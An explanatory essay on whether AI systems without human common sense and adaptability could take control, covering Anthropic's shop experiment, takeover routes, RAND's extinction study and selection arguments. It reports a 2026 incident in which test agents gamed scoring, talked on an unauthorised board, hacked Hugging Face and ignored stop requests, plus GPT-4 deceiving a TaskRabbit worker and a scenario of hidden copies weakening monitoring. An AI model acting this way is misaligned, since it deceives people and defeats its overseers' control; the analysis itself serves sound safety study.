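A shopkeeper has to make many small judgements over weeks, and a bad one can affect later ones. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with the safety testing firm Andon Labs. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. Its errors, and those of the models that replaced it, were of four main kinds:

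- *Failure to use an obvious fact.* Claude charged $3 for a soft drink that staff could take free from a nearby fridge, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.
- *Invention.* It made up a payment account, and on 1 April it insisted that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blazer, as Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* describes.
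- *Giving in to customers.* Staff talked it into discounts and got it to sell them cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, at a loss.
- *Ignorance of rules.* In the second phase, it offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, added customer-tracking software, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic says weeks with a loss became rare. Both the models and their tools improved, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better judgement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customers could still manipulate the shopkeeper, which was too friendly and still made legal mistakes.

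An odd decision is not always an error. In Anthropic's *project deal* (2026), in which Claude agents traded goods on people's behalf, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, after its owner had said it could buy itself something for under $5.

As models improve, their mistakes become harder to spot. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models 91 office tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, messages and other files. The weaker models overlooked whole files or produced unusable work. The stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several documents, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks.

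### Brittle imitation or a falling error rate

Marcus and Davis see results like these as signs of imitation. They think a model learns patterns that work for familiar questions and fail when the question changes. The history they wrote with Kocijan uses the trophy example to explain what is missing. Someone who understands that a large object won't fit in a small container can use that fact to interpret a sentence, follow a film of someone packing, or load a van, so a model that can use it only to interpret pronouns has learned much less.

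In 2024 Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, and Martha Lewis tested this kind of brittleness by giving people and GPT models letter puzzles, such as working out what "ijkl" becomes if "abcd" becomes "abce". When the puzzles used an alphabet in scrambled order, people still did well, but the models' scores fell. The models were from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and newer ones might do better.

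More optimistic researchers point out that the best models' error rate on SimpleBench fell from 58 per cent to about 13 per cent in two years, if the September figures are right. Most of the benchmark's questions are private, so leaks are a less likely explanation. These researchers add that people also fail trick questions without being thought to lack common sense. More than a quarter of those surveyed would have walked to the car wash.

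That comparison is fair for single questions but does not explain everything. A person who chose to walk would probably notice the mistake on the way out the door, while the models that ran Anthropic's shop repeated some errors after customers pointed them out. The critics' claim that models only imitate is also hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that models usually have the knowledge they fail to use. The results count strongly against the claim that training on data can never supply everyday knowledge. The "not yet" version of the common sense claim still holds for video and for using everyday knowledge reliably.

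Two kinds of test could help settle the dispute. One would change a single relevant fact in a question and then several irrelevant ones. A model with common sense should answer "drive" whether the car wash is 20 metres or two kilometres away, and change its answer if the car is already there. The other would test the same fact in different forms, by asking the pronoun question about the trophy, showing a video of someone packing it, and having a robot choose the suitcase. Gains from training on all three together would suggest general knowledge of size, while gains on the pronoun question alone would support the critics.

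Testers could also measure how hard it is to find new failures. Until 15 December 2026, Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. It could record how many questions people try before they find one, then repeat the exercise with later models. If models only imitate, people should keep finding failures about as easily, however many old questions the models have learned to answer. If models are acquiring common sense, finding each failure should take more tries, and a larger share of the questions models still get wrong should be ones that people get wrong too.

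## Whether a takeover requires machines to match humans

Keeping all three advantages would protect people only if a machine that lacked one of them could not take control. The Spanish conquest of Mexico gives some reason to doubt this. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He did not speak the local languages, knew little about the country and could not easily replace his losses. Two years later he had taken the Aztec capital, helped by an interpreter, tens of thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule, and a smallpox epidemic. In a 2020 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this and similar conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. The precedent is loose, because the Spaniards had ordinary common sense and received reinforcements, but it shows that attackers can get what they lack from other people.

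AI systems might take control in a sudden conflict, through people they persuade or pay, or because people gradually hand over decisions to them. Each route would require different abilities.

### Sudden conflict

In a sudden conflict, AI systems would use force or sabotage to seize control before people could organise a defence. The systems would need to be very adaptable, because the defenders would change tactics and deliberately create unfamiliar situations. A blind spot like KataGo's would affect every copy of a hostile model. The systems would also need enough common sense to predict what frightened people would do. Cheap reproduction would matter less during a fight that lasted days than afterwards, when the winner had to replace what the fighting had destroyed.

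RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The robots of 2026 would make poor soldiers because they fail at most tasks they haven't practised, but an attack on computer networks would not require robots.

A RAND report of May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team's hypothesis was that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". The first two traits are close to the human advantages of adaptability and cheap reproduction. The team then looked for scenarios that would disprove the hypothesis.

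- *Nuclear war.* Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive.
- *Disease.* A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI system would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
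- *Deliberate heating.* Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make it uninhabitable.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls the heating scenario a "potential falsification of our hypothesis" but adds that AI's part in such a scheme is unclear. The team also could not rule out extinction by disease. Being adaptable and numerous therefore makes people very hard to wipe out, but does not guarantee their survival.

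Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. It would need to keep running without people to maintain it.

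Matching humans in general is not on the list, though the third item requires social common sense and the fourth requires most of the skills that robots still lack. The list also applies only to extinction, because Vermeer's team deliberately left out lesser disasters, including the collapse of society. The report therefore does not assess a takeover that leaves people alive.

### Machines that need people

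The best argument that human advantages protect us rests on the fourth item. AI systems run on electricity, and people operate the power stations, deliver the fuel, repair the cables and make the chips. Most data centres store only enough diesel to run their backup generators for a few days. If a disease killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report. An AI system that destroyed humanity would therefore destroy itself, and one that only lost people's cooperation might not last much longer. Greater intelligence would not help unless it gave the system another way to do this work.

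Cotra calls the ability to do without this help self-sufficiency. She debates it with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Her test is whether AI systems could maintain themselves and keep increasing in number if a plague killed all humans. They would need robots to run the mines, factories, power stations and chip plants. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), she called this plausible within 5 to 10 years, and in the debate she considers it more likely than not within 10. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

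Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls them, which could improve quickly. Lee expects the robots' bodies to cause more delay, because a robot is not worth having if its elbow motor wears out after a week. He recalls seeing small delivery robots work well on pavements six years earlier. They seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

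Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that much of the knowledge is unwritten, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. This is Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge, applied to a factory. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial motive to train AI systems on this work, and that a sufficiently capable system could relearn the rest by trial and error.

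Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, which is only about 1 per cent of the world's 3.6 billion workers. In principle, the other 99 per cent could refuse to help and the machines would keep running, provided the workers who stayed had the right skills and were in the right places. Those conditions are hard to meet. Lee points out that if a Chilean mine supplies an essential metal, somebody has to be at that mine. A strike by a few thousand chip engineers might do more damage than one by millions of office workers. Nobody has carefully counted how many people are needed, and Cotra would like researchers to track how the number changes.

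The main weakness of the argument is that machines that depend on people have a reason to keep them alive but need not let them decide anything. In the late nineteenth century, about a thousand senior British officials governed more than 250 million people in India, and could not have done so without Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. Indians later used this dependence against the British by refusing en masse to cooperate, which helped end British rule in 1947. People whose work is needed can therefore take back control, but they have to organise, and their rulers will try to stop them.

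People would also depend more on the machines. If hospitals, banks and food deliveries ran on AI, switching it off could hurt the public long before it defeated the AI systems. Workers' threats to strike would also be less convincing if their own families would go hungry first.

### Control through persuaded or paid people

An AI system that cannot do physical work might get people to do it. Lee thinks that at least a decade before robots can replace people, an AI system could in principle run a whole society through workers who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as they were told. He hopes people would refuse. If they obeyed, the system would not need to match humans in adaptability or reproduction, because it could use their hands and their ability to handle unusual situations, and they would keep having children without its help.

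An AI takeover would need only enough human helpers to do the work that machines could not. Cotra worries most about a time when robots do nearly everything and AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people. A small group of willing defectors or people acting under threat could then keep the systems running against everyone else's wishes.

The simplest way to get help is to pay for it. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. A worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had helped with the practical steps, so GPT-4 did not hire the worker entirely on its own.

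Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents book people for errands and other physical tasks. Many people offered their services, but there was little real work at first, and a reporter for *Wired* who signed up found mostly jobs promoting AI companies. The site gives agents a convenient way to hire people, but it doesn't show that they can manage a long project through strangers. Agents that run a real café and shop with human staff are a closer test of that ability, although people set up those businesses and can close them.

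This route depends heavily on social common sense. The model that ran Anthropic's office shop was easy to talk into discounts, and hired helpers could cheat a gullible employer in the same way. Recruiting people for something obviously suspicious also risks exposure. If an agent approaches n people and each independently reports it with probability r, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.001, an agent that approaches 100 people has a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden. If it approaches 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. A crude appeal to huge numbers of people would therefore probably fail, even if many agreed to help. But the calculation doesn't cover requests that look innocent, since someone paid to install a computer may not know what it is for. It also doesn't cover supporters who knowingly work for an AI system and approve of it. A politician or general who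 used AI to seize power could give it far more help than thousands of casual workers, and might then be unable to govern without it.

### Gradual transfer of decisions

Control could also pass to machines without any attack or plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever seeks power. Their argument runs roughly like this:

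1. The economy, governments and culture serve people's interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote, choose what to buy and protest, but also because these institutions need human work and thought.
3. Companies and governments that replace people with better or cheaper AI systems will outcompete those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
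5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. People could therefore permanently lose the power to shape their future, and perhaps even the means to survive.

The economic part of the argument starts from workers' share of American national income, which has been about 60 per cent for over a century, and household spending, which makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies mostly serve people because people have money, which most of them get by working. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete, so the early stages could feel like prosperity.

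They compare future governments with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these states depend less on taxing their citizens, they can ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it would no longer have to worry that human ones might refuse an order. It could give everyone a generous income, but people would then depend on its goodwill while having little to bargain with.

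A takeover would not require any machine to match a human in all three respects. An employer only needs a system that does a particular job well enough for the price. The employer may still use a program that fails in unusual situations if those situations are rare, or if customers suffer the consequences of its mistakes.

Human advantages could still limit the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become more competitive than people in almost every role. But if robots cannot do the work of miners and caretakers, employers will still need these workers, who can go on strike. Decisions may pass to machines well before manual work does, as in Lee's society of people with earpieces. Such a transfer becomes a takeover only when people can no longer reverse it, and they have a chance to reverse it as long as their labour is essential.

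Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks scenarios like this leave out too much human resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that they include feedback that worsens the loss of control but not feedback that could slow or reverse it. He points out that people act on what they expect to happen, so a rumour that a sound bank is failing can ruin it by making customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of an AI takeover could cause a social upheaval before any machine was able to take over. In effect, he is arguing that societies can adapt, not just individuals.

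The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why society would drift smoothly towards disaster. Jedlička is therefore right that events could take many other courses, but he does not show that resistance would succeed. Resistance has a better chance early on, while employers and armies still depend on people.

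### Natural selection and the fate of the horse

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a more general reason to expect people to lose control in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Natural selection requires only that things vary, that later versions inherit features of earlier ones, and that some versions spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies produce many models, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do best. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour systems that act with little supervision, and that these may also deceive people or seek power, even if nobody wants them to.

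A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose one type of system starts with a share p of the market and its numbers grow w times as fast each year as those of its rivals. After n years, its numbers relative to theirs are

p / (1 − p) × wⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and w = 1.1, it has 54 per cent of the market after 50 years. Companies now replace their models every few months, so selection among AI systems could be much faster.

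The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected in "The Selfish Machine?" (2024) that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Wild animals became selfish because those that looked after themselves left more offspring, whereas dogs became friendly because people chose which ones could breed. If developers discard disobedient models, selection should favour obedience. This objection is good as long as people control which models survive and can tell which ones are obedient. A model that behaves well only when someone is checking would look obedient and be kept.

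Hendrycks's argument does not yet predict how large the risk is. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) begins to make similar ideas easier to measure by deriving three risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

Horses, like humans, were adaptable and cheap to breed, but machines replaced most of them. The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses in the early 1980s. Horses pulled ploughs, coaches, barges and guns. A mare can produce a foal without skilled labour, and the foal can start work within about four years, far sooner than a child. When railways took over long-distance travel, horses did more of the short trips to and from stations, and their numbers kept rising. But engines later took over short trips and farm work too, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 21 million in 1900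 to about 3 million in 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark noted that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it eventually became too low to pay for their feed.

Humans differ from horses in important ways. Horses could adapt to many kinds of pulling and carrying, but they could not learn to repair engines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, whose book spread the joke about unskilled labour, pointed out in "Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?" (2015) that people can own machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce, and that people often want to be served by other people. People also decide for themselves how many children to have, whereas owners decided how many horses to breed.

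These objections show that people could lose their economic value without sharing the horses' fate. But property and voting rights depend on courts, police and armies. People can defend those rights as long as they staff these institutions, but if machines replace them, the rights will depend on the machines' obedience. The horse comparison is therefore good evidence that being adaptable and cheap to produce does not guarantee a job, but weak evidence that people will lose control.

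### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what large numbers of AI agents can do together, and of how badly they can judge a situation. OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit security flaws. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but many found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

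Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

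Many of the agents had been given tasks they could not complete as instructed. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. They divided up the work, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would inform the group. Together, they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

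The attack did not improve the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents already had the answers that the scoring program checked for. They kept going because they had read about another version of the test and wrongly concluded that the program would also check how they had got those answers. Agents also interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

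This is the kind of mistake to expect from copies with the same training. A mixed group of people might have included someone who asked whether the scoring worked that way, or who refused to break into another company's computers. Once the attack had begun, over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Hundreds of copies could do more work than one, but their judgement was not much better, and the attack succeeded despite their poor judgement.

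The incident also weakens the comparison between AI development and dog breeding. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them. The company had partly selected for cheating when it wanted agents that completed tasks.

People were slow to detect what the agents were doing. An internal team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. A security alert led OpenAI to discover the agents' activity on 19 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then began shutting down the test and quarantined the research model's weights. Activity on the message board had already fallen sharply, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs.

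This was not a takeover, and there is no evidence that the agents wanted control of anything beyond their test. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure their hacking skills, and had assigned each agent to exploit one specified flaw in one specified program. The agents depended throughout on computers that OpenAI owned and could turn off. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They say its analysis contained errors and could have been misleading.

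OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay from August. She writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. In her scenario, the group would weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models while staff kept supplying it with computing power. As the company gave its models more work, the group could gain control of AI development, and later of the governments and armies that relied on it.

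The scenario combines deception with the gradual transfer of decisions, so the machines would not need to be self-sufficient at the start. People would keep supplying electricity and chips because they thought the systems were working for them. But the later steps are much less certain than the first. One reader of the essay listed possible mechanisms for a takeover, including a robot coup and new kinds of weapons, and thought most would be unavailable within six months. Cotra's "50%" is an impression rather than a measurement. Hiding inside a company would also be much harder if the company were looking for intruders.

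### Whether missing common sense makes a machine safer

Poor judgement could make a capable machine safer because it would spoil the machine's plans. To take over through people, the machine would have to tell which of them it could trust, and in a long conflict it would have to notice when its assumptions were wrong. A system that fails at either is likely to expose itself early. Clumsy attempts also give people a warning and a chance to improve their defences. Cotra fears that future agents will be better at hiding what they do, so that there may be no further warning as clear as the one in July.

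But a machine can do damage without good judgement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family's cat for dinner. The robot is a competent cook and is trying to help, but it doesn't understand that the cat matters more to the family than a meal. A more powerful system with the same weakness could do far more harm before anyone corrected it.

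The psychologist Steven Pinker finds such stories incoherent. He argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that a machine clever enough to take over the world would not be so stupid as to misunderstand a simple request. This is a reasonable objection to stories about a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding people, since a takeover would probably require it to understand them. It is less convincing for machines with uneven abilities, such as the agents that were capable enough to break into a well-defended company but did so to solve a problem they didn't actually have.

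Pinker's objection also assumes that a machine that understands what people want will do it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July attack recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped over the question of permission, and another that then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. These agents knew enough to recognise the problem, but their training had not made them act on that knowledge, so teaching them more about what people consider acceptable might not have changed much.

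A machine with poor judgement might also attempt a takeover that a more sensible one would consider hopeless. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from each failure and might shut down the systems responsible. The July attack led OpenAI to tighten its controls and delay some training. Whether repeated blunders make people safer therefore depends on how much harm the first ones do and whether people respond before the next.
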